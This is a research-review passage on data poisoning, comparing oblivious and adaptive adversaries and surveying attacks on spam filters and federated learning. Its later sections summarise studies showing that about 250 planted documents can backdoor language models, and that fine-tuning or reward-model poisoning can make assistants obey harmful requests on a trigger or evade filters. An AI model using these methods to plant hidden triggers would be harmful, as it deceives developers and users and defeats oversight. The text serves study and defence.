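Blanc and Valiant show that a similar replacement always exists after subsampling. They group the datasets that the adaptive adversary might produce. In each group, a random part of the data must look like independent draws, and the oblivious adversary must be allowed to choose the distribution of those draws. These requirements conflict. Very small groups make the draws nearly independent, but a group with a single dataset may be far from any permitted distribution. Putting every dataset in one group gives a permitted distribution, but the draws can then fail to look independent, as the coin example shows.

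The proof finds a compromise by revealing the values of a few samples and grouping the datasets that agree on them. In the coin example, revealing one toss is enough because it shows whether all the others are heads or tails. In general, ignoring constants, the proof reveals n² ln k/ε² samples to make the rest nearly independent. The whole dataset must be larger than the revealed part by another factor of n² ln k/ε², so that revealing those samples doesn't push a group too far from a permitted distribution. Multiplying the two factors gives the bound on m.

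### The unavoidable price

Some increase in the sample size is necessary. Blanc and Valiant prove this using the problem of estimating how many equally likely values a distribution has. Suppose numbered tickets are drawn from a drum and each is put back before the next draw. In 5,000 draws, about 12 pairs match if the drum holds a million tickets and about 25 if it holds half a million, so the number of tickets can be estimated from the repeats. An oblivious adversary can keep a few tickets out of the drum, but this hardly affects the repeats. An adaptive adversary sees the draws and can eliminate every repeat by removing around 0.5% of them.

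The learner needs close to the square root of the number of tickets in draws against the oblivious adversary, and nearly as many draws as there are tickets against the adaptive one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a task that takes n samples against an oblivious adversary can thus take n² against an adaptive one. For n = 100 and an adaptive adversary who deletes samples, the number needed in the worst case is between 10⁴ and 5×10¹¹, ignoring constants.

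Blanc and Valiant cite two further separations between oblivious and adaptive adversaries who add samples. In 2023 Clément Canonne and colleagues showed that testing the mean of bell-curve data can take n samples against the oblivious adversary and about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one, so 1,000 samples become about 10,000. The other separation is a task with infinitely many possible samples. A learner can solve it against the oblivious adversary, but no finite number of samples is enough against the adaptive one.

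The equivalence is consistent with the large gap between malicious and nasty noise in the previous section, because only the nasty adversary chooses which samples to overwrite. That choice helps even an adversary who never sees the samples. In the earlier example, an attacker who had to use correct labels removed nearly every newsletter from the training data. An oblivious adversary who can choose what to replace can do the same by deciding in advance to replace any newsletter in the data.

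In targeted attacks, seeing the target can matter more than seeing the sample. Chornomaz and colleagues prove the lower bound of order √(dη) on excess error in the agnostic case by shifting the distribution, without using the drawn sample, so the bound also holds for an adversary who sees only the target and its label. Their learner keeps the excess error to the same order, up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary who also sees the sample.

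### Seeing the seed

A deterministic learner always gives the same answer for the same training data. Hanneke and colleagues showed that when no hypothesis is perfect, a targeted attack can push the error of any such learner close to 1. This is possible because the learner's answer has to switch somewhere. In the earlier coin example, the learner sees n tosses and predicts one more, answering heads for some series of tosses and tails for all others. As the coin's bias goes from always tails to always heads, the probability that a sensible learner answers heads goes from 0 to 1, so at some bias it is exactly one half.

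At that bias, nearly every series is only a few changes away from one with the opposite answer. Whatever rule the learner uses, an adversary who may change 211 of 10,000 tosses, or 2.1%, can get whichever answer they want at least 99% of the time. With a million tosses, 0.21% is enough, and the share keeps shrinking as the data grows. These figures come from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity strays from its average when no single toss affects it much. The adversary looks at the toss the learner has to predict and picks the opposite answer.

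A randomised learner avoids the sharp switch because its probability of answering heads changes gradually. One example is the learner from the previous section, which follows the majority of about 1/η random tosses.

This seems to require that the adversary can't see the random choices. Suppose the learner picks 100 of 10,000 tosses, and the adversary knows which ones and may change 100. The adversary can then rewrite every toss the learner will use, so subsampling with a public seed is no defence here.

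Chornomaz and colleagues proved that a learner can make its randomness public and lose nothing, provided it uses that randomness differently. The new learner calculates the probability that the original learner would answer heads on the given data. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and answers heads if r is at most that probability. If the original learner takes the majority of 100 tosses picked at random from the 10,000, this probability depends only on how many of the 10,000 are heads, so the new learner can calculate it exactly.

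Suppose the toss to predict is heads, so the adversary wants the learner to answer tails. With a fair coin and 1% of the tosses altered, the adversary can lower the probability that the learner answers heads from 50% to about 42%. The learner answers heads when its random number r is below this probability. If r is 0.30, no permitted change is large enough and the learner still answers heads. If r is 0.45, the attack succeeds, and if r is 0.70, the learner is wrong even without an attack. The adversary wins whenever r is above about 0.42, which happens about 58% of the time. Seeing r tells the adversary whether the attack will work, but an adversary who can't see r wins equally often.

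The theorem requires the distribution and the target to be independent of r. An adversary who saw r before choosing the target would pick an input whose probability is just on the correct side of r, where a small change flips the answer.

### Seeing the model's state

As Mahloujifar and colleagues note, the adversary in malicious noise knows the learner's full state, including its randomness, which most work on poisoning does not assume. The bounds of Kearns and Li therefore also limit how much this knowledge can help the adversary. Their adversary with the mislabelled newsletters never uses the learner's state and still forces an error of η/(1 − η). Their learner keeps the error to about 4η even if the adversary uses everything it knows. At η = 1%, these errors are about 1% and 4%. So when a perfect hypothesis exists and data and computing time are plentiful, seeing the state can raise the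 lowest error a learner can guarantee by a factor of about four at most.

Seeing the learner's state helps an attacker much more when the learner keeps a random sample of a stream. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) studied an adversary who chooses every element of the stream, so η is 100%, and sees after each one whether the learner kept it. They asked whether the kept elements still represent the stream.

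In the simplest attack, the elements are numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner keeps each with a fixed probability. The adversary always submits the midpoint of a range, which at first runs from 0 to 1. If the learner keeps the number, the adversary continues with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half.

| Number submitted | Kept? | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
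| 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Yes | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

The attacker chooses each new number to be larger than every number the learner has kept and smaller than every number it has discarded. The learner's sample therefore ends up as exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, however long the stream is, and the sample's median is far too low.

The attack needs extremely precise numbers, because every step halves the range. A stream of 10,000 elements requires about 10,000 binary digits, while a pixel value usually has eight. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that with fewer possible values, a moderately larger sample is safe against any strategy. They consider reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of elements and replaces a random one whenever it accepts a new one. Let R be the collection of sets whose share of the stream the sample should reproduce,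 for example all intervals of numbers. The sample gets every share right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if its size is at least

$$\frac{2\,\big(\ln|R| + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For intervals of 32-bit numbers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, that sample size is about 9,800 elements, regardless of the length of the stream. If the adversary has to fix the stream in advance, the VC dimension replaces ln|R| (with a different constant), which here means 2 instead of 44. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a collection with VC dimension 1 for which a sample much smaller than ln|R|/ln n fails on a stream of n elements, so a sample size based on the VC dimension alone is not enough against an adversary that adapts the stream. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) connects the extra sample size to online learnability, the ability to learn from data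 that arrive one at a time.

If a deterministic algorithm works on every fixed stream, it also works on whatever stream this kind of adversary produces, because watching the algorithm reveals nothing the adversary couldn't have calculated beforehand. Deterministic algorithms still do badly in the coin problem because none of them works on all the corrupted streams, even when those streams are fixed in advance.

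### Attackers who see almost nothing

*Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) studies a blind attacker, who sees neither the training data nor the algorithm. Unlike an oblivious adversary, who knows the true distribution, this attacker knows only a family of distributions that contains it. One motive for the work is privacy, since people may want to send an online service made-up data to stop it from estimating their income or medical history.

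Beatson and colleagues prove that once the fraction of fake data, η, reaches 50%, an attacker can make two candidate distributions impossible to tell apart. For example, suppose a service knows that half of someone's searches are fake, and it sees equally many about cycling and about sailing. Either hobby could be the real one, and more searches won't settle the question.

For smaller shares, they analyse a mimic attack, in which the fake data come from the same family as the real data. The learner knows η and the family but not which member of it the attacker chose. In the worst case, n samples are worth no more than

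$$\frac{(1-2\eta)^2}{\eta}\,n$$

clean ones. At η = 40%, a sample of 10,000 is worth at most 1,000, even though 6,000 of its points are genuine. At η = 25% the formula gives n, so for that share or less it provides no limit.

A second attack draws the fake data uniformly from everything possible, and the learner knows this. Suppose the learner wants the average of numbers between −1 and 1, and 80% of its data are fake. The fake numbers average 0, so a true average of 0.5 appears as 0.1. Multiplying by five corrects this but also multiplies the random error by five, so the learner needs roughly 25 times as much data for the same precision. In general, if the range of possible data has a volume of 1, a sample of n points with a fraction η of fakes is at most as useful as (1 − η)²n/η genuine points. At η = 80%, this is 5% of the sample size, although 20% of the points are genuine. The bound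 is lower than the number of genuine points only when η is above 50%.

Both bounds hold for every learning algorithm, but neither restricts the learner when the attacker controls 2.5% of the data, as in the CIFAR-10 attack. An adversary who knows the true distribution and controls any share η of the data can provably force an error of about η. This difference doesn't prove that small blind attacks are harmless, because Beatson and colleagues caution that their bounds may not be tight. The mimic bound also depends on an unlucky pairing of real and fake distributions, which a blind attacker can't arrange.

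### Why knowledge matters more in experiments

The attacker's knowledge made a large difference in many of the earlier experiments, including the attack on the malware detector. These results are compatible with the equivalence theorem because the experiments hold the learner fixed, while the theorem allows for redesigning it. For example, the learner that looks for multiples of 100 is extremely sensitive to what the adversary sees until it is redesigned to use subsampling.

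A more realistic case is the lasso, a common method for choosing the relevant features in a regression. Blanc, Lange and colleagues report a 2021 result about a procedure based on the lasso, which picks the right features if the adversary adds samples without seeing the data, but often picks the wrong ones if the adversary sees the data first. Their theorem implies that the procedure would succeed against both adversaries if it subsampled first.

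Many of the attackers in the experiments also lacked knowledge of the algorithm, the features or the distribution, all of which the oblivious adversary has. The attackers most comparable to that adversary had other data from the same source as the training data. They did almost as well as fully informed attackers against the image network but clearly worse against the malware detector. Neither result follows from the theorem, because nobody had redesigned those learners to withstand an adaptive adversary.

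The theorem also guarantees nothing useful for datasets of ordinary size. With 50,000 samples, k = 2, ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, it covers a learner that trains on fewer than two of them. Blanc and Valiant still suggest that practitioners try subsampling, which may work much better than the proof guarantees. However, a random subsample contains the same share of poison on average and gives the learner fewer clean samples. Chornomaz and colleagues add that an ordinary learner trained on a small random subsample may still change its answer after a few targeted changes, so subsampling alone doesn't achieve their optimal rate.

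### Secrecy as a defence

Blanc and Valiant also take their theorem to show that private data make a learner little more robust than public data do. This applies when the learner can get a much larger sample and the attacker already knows the distribution the data come from. An attacker who can collect emails or photographs similar to the learner's comes close to knowing it. Someone with a small dataset and a learner they can't change may still have good reason to keep the data private.

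Randomness is easier to protect. The learner can draw a new seed for every training run after the data are final, so a fixed attacker cannot have seen it. This is enough for subsampling. If others must be able to check the seed in advance, the construction with the single number r preserves the guarantee against targeted attacks. A learner that samples from a live stream must either hide which elements it keeps or keep more of them.

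The case for hiding the algorithm is weaker. The oblivious adversary already knows the algorithm, and the blind attacker's bounds hold whichever algorithm the learner uses. A secret list of features protected the malware detector against attackers who had one attempt and no feedback. But the detector has to keep using those features, and an attacker with repeated access can discover some secrets by experiment, as the attacker in the first section did with the filter's limit.

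## Evidence from spam filters, federated learning and large language models

In the experiments and proofs so far, the researchers decided what the attacker knew. Someone attacking a deployed system has to obtain that knowledge, and the owner can often withhold it.

### Spam filters

POPFile is an email filter that learns from each user's mail how likely each word is to appear in spam, then combines these probabilities to classify a message. Filters of this kind are called Bayesian. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, tested attacks on it in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) discusses these tests and distinguishes passive attacks, in which the spammer never learns what happened to a message, from active ones, in which the spammer does. In the passive test, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got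 through. In the active test, a remote image in each message revealed whether it had arrived, and a second Bayesian filter learned from the results. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

The active attack worked, but Graham-Cumming judged it impractical. Each person's filter may classify different words as innocent, so the spammer would have to start again with each recipient. Blocking remote images also cuts off the spammer's feedback, and Atwood notes in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that Microsoft's Outlook Express began blocking them by default for unknown senders.

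These two tests are a rare comparison of one attacker with and without feedback on the same system. Neither was strictly a poisoning attack, because the messages were meant to get past a trained filter, not to change it.

An attacker could partly replace the feedback with other knowledge. Graham-Cumming (2004), in the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, reports that he also tried picking words from public web pages that mentioned his email address. His filter classed about 40% of the uncommon words on those pages as purely legitimate. This was less effective than the active attack, but a spammer could do it. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited a detail of how POPFile counts words and estimated that 50–80% of messages using this attack would get through. They based the estimate on the word statistics of several long-time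 users, not on a large trial.

The second attack could also poison the filter, because the filter learns from users' corrections. Guillion and Graham-Cumming wrote messages with words chosen to match an ordinary email that POPFile had accepted with near certainty. After they reported three of these messages as spam, POPFile rejected the email. Limiting how often one word counts would stop the attack.

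Graham-Cumming's 2006 article also tests poisoning without feedback. If a word appears in 500 of 1,000 spam messages, the filter puts its frequency in spam at 50%. If an attacker then sends 9,000 more spam messages that each contain one meaningless word, the frequency drops to 5%, and the original word counts for less as evidence of spam. Graham-Cumming added as many as 341,700 such messages to a stream of 10,075 real ones, which made the stream 97% poison, and the filter retrained on its own verdicts. Its detection rate fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let through about 100 more spam messages, but it became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

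More carefully chosen words did more damage. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 report by Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam in a filter's training data. The share of messages marked as spam that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The attacker only had to guess which words people use in ordinary mail, and needed no feedback.

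### Federated learning

The gradient attacks described earlier target federated learning, in which participants train a shared model while keeping their own data. Google uses it to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard. In each round the server sends the current model to some of the participants, so any attacker among them sees it. These participants train the model briefly and return the changes to its parameters, called updates, which the server averages.

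Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked how much of this feedback a real attacker would get. They point out that the model a phone uses for predictions is not the one it is helping to train. An attacker who only feeds false data to an app can't query the model in training, and has to break into the phone to see it. They concluded that two kinds of attacker are realistic:

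- A data poisoner corrupts the data on up to 0.1% of devices once, before training, and gets no feedback.
- A model poisoner breaks into up to 0.01% of devices, sees the weights whenever the server picks one of them, and can send back any update.

In earlier studies of accuracy-degrading attacks, the attacker controlled 20–50% of participants. For an app with a billion installations, 25% is 250 million phones, while 0.01% is 100,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues based their limits on surveys of the field and discussions with experts. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems but may also have had a reason to think them safe.

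The table shows accuracy when the server simply averages the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of nine or ten points from one device in 10,000 is not negligible, although Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain, because elsewhere the same paper gives the loss as about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, which reverses which attack does more damage.

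Two features of the experiments make the damage look smaller. First, each figure is the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruins the model late in training hardly shows. Second, the simulated server picked only 25 to 50 devices per round. If 0.01% of all devices are malicious and the server picks 50, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious device. According to the paper, real systems may pick up to 5,000, which would raise that to about two rounds in five. Under plain averaging, a single malicious update can wreck the model, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found that model poisoning became more effective with more devices per round.

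Their case is much stronger for servers with a simple defence such as norm-bounding, which shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. Under norm-bounding, no attack at the realistic shares lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets. In a separate test, model poisoners controlled 0.1% of devices, ten times the realistic share, and kept attacking for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm-bounding and was unaffected under Multi-Krum, the gradient filter described earlier.

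These results don't show how much feedback alone helps an attacker, since the model poisoner both sees the model and can send updates that no data would produce. Knowledge of the learner did matter to one data poisoner, which used a surrogate model to choose false labels and was less effective when the surrogate had a different architecture from the learner's.

Data poisoning had no effect on federated learning among a few dozen banks or hospitals, even under plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test model poisoning in this setting because they thought it unlikely that anyone would break into such an organisation and remain there throughout training. That judgement about motives and security might not hold for a determined insider.

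*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) considers an attacker who adds fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. The server sends these devices the model, as it does every participant, so the attacker gets feedback without knowing the other participants' data or the server's defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that a production system prevents attackers from creating fake accounts in large numbers. If it doesn't, feedback is much easier to get than they supposed.

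Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), in *BadSampler*, describe an attack in which malicious participants raise the model's error on new data by choosing which of their own unaltered, correctly labelled samples to train on. They report that this lowered accuracy by up to 8.98% under FLTrust, one of the strongest defences. They describe their conditions as those of production systems, but let the attacker control up to 10% of participants. The attacker must also control the training software on those participants' devices, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put the limit for that kind of access at 0.01% of participants.

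### Documents planted in a language model's training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it taken from the public web. Outsiders can publish web pages, but they usually don't know the training settings, the rest of the data or the state of the model. Until recently, researchers measured poisoning attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that the attacker controls, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

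Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

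The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

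The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor.

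Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model saw. The model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed into a few batches, perhaps because it has to train on them in a certain number of separate steps.

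They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For the Llama model, the number of poisoned samples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

It is unclear whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models realistic safety training, and when they continued to train the Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They call earlier evidence on this question inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning, but its larger models had trained on unusually little text for their size. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models,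 but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in particular circumstances might need many more poisoned documents.

### Why a backdoor is easier than a general loss of accuracy

Extending the one-point example shows why the size of the dataset matters so little. Each sample gets a second input, t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the learner fits y = wx + vt. All the clean points have x = 1, t = 0 and y = 1. The attacker adds one point with x = 1, t = 1 and y = −1. Least squares fits every point exactly with w = 1 and v = −2, so the model is right on clean inputs and gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. Adding more clean points does not change this, because they have t = 0 and their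 errors do not depend on v.

Without the trigger, the clean points counteract the same poisoned point. It lowers w to 0.82 when there are ten clean points, but only to 0.998 when there are a thousand.

A learner that trains step by step needs more than one poisoned sample. Suppose w is already 1, v starts at 0 and each poisoned sample changes v enough to close a tenth of the remaining gap between the prediction and −1. If the clean samples keep w at 1, the prediction on triggered inputs turns negative after seven poisoned samples, however many clean ones separate them. The attacker can choose all seven without knowing the model's state. In a real network, clean and triggered inputs share parameters, so clean training can gradually weaken the backdoor, as it did in Pythia.

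Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a more realistic case where ordinary inputs also vary in the direction of the trigger. The data form two bell-shaped clusters, one per class. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and relabels those samples as the other class. The learner is a single artificial neuron with a linear part and a squared part. The squared part responds to one direction in the input, and in the main analysis that direction already matches the trigger.

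When the amount of poison, π, is small, the backdoor's success rate provably rises in proportion to π, while accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π². Clean accuracy changes so little because the poison shifts the boundary towards one class and away from the other, so one class's gain nearly offsets the other's loss. For example, if both classes start at 93.3% accuracy, a shift that lowers one to 91.9% raises the other to 94.5%. The average falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss.

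The theorem also gives the trigger strength α needed for a chosen success rate. With a purely linear model, α must grow as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. With the squared part, α grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and α = 1, the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time with the squared part and 15% without it.

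Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that result. In their formula, the required trigger strength still depends on the poisoned share. If the clean data grow about 22-fold and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the trigger has to become about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times for the linear model. Souly and colleagues got similar results at every model size without strengthening the trigger. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a neuron already aligned with the right direction, while a language model has to learn the trigger from a few hundred examples.

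Seddik and Seddik did not study accuracy-degrading attacks, but a similar argument suggests why these are harder. A well-trained model is close to the point where its test loss is lowest, and near that point small changes to the model barely raise the loss. In the original one-point example, moving w from 1 to 0.99 raises the test loss by 0.0001, and moving it to 0.9 raises it by 0.01. To do noticeable damage, the attacker must move the model a long way against the influence of all the clean data. This argument does not hold for every problem. With the newsletters in the spam example, the error grew in proportion to the poisoned share, but the distribution there suited the attack exactly.

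The metagradient attack on CIFAR-10 caused large losses with 2.5% poison, but that attacker could simulate the whole training many times. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 2.5% of the training text would be 6.5 billion tokens, about 15,000 times as much as the 250 documents. An attack on a language model wouldn't have to use the same share, and the result for images doesn't show what share would be enough.

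### Computed text and poisoned ratings

Computing the poison can still help an attacker hide a backdoor. *Winter Soldier*, a 2025 paper by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues that Souly and colleagues cite, uses gradients to optimise training text for a language model. The model learns to give a particular response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data, so a filter that searches the data for the planted behaviour would find nothing. To compute the gradients, the attacker must have the model or a surrogate for it, which the attacker with 250 documents did not need.

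Companies also train assistants on human ratings of their answers, and attackers can poison these ratings too. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the comparisons from which a reward model learns what people prefer. The assistant is then trained to score well with that reward model, so the false comparisons affect it indirectly. Their attacker has to supply false comparisons but doesn't have to watch the assistant train. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, described earlier, is closer to an ordinary user and can only vote on the model's own answers, so that attack does depend on feedback from the model.

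### Incidents and surveys

The best-documented poisoning attempts outside the laboratory are crude. Spammers have long padded their messages with random dictionary words, and people who build filters see such messages all the time. Filter builders disagreed about the effect, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their positions matched their commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said the padding worked against Bayesian filters, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. In published tests, random words often made spam easier to catch, because legitimate mail uses a narrower vocabulary.

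Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts over the previous winter to skew Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. This is a first-hand account of real poisoning attempts, but it comes from Google itself, and Bursztein did not say how much damage they did.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case, but it is a doubtful example of poisoning. Microsoft took it offline within a day of its release in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay would repeat phrases on request, and it is not publicly known how many of the posts came from what it had learned. There is no evidence in any of these cases that anyone computed samples to target the learner.

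Surveys show that companies worry about poisoning, but they don't measure how often it happens. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, asked people at 28 organisations which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, and poisoning was the most common answer. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their systems with the assumptions in research papers. They concluded that researchers often assume attackers have information that would rarely be available in practice. An organisation may fail to notice a successful attack, particularly a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred.
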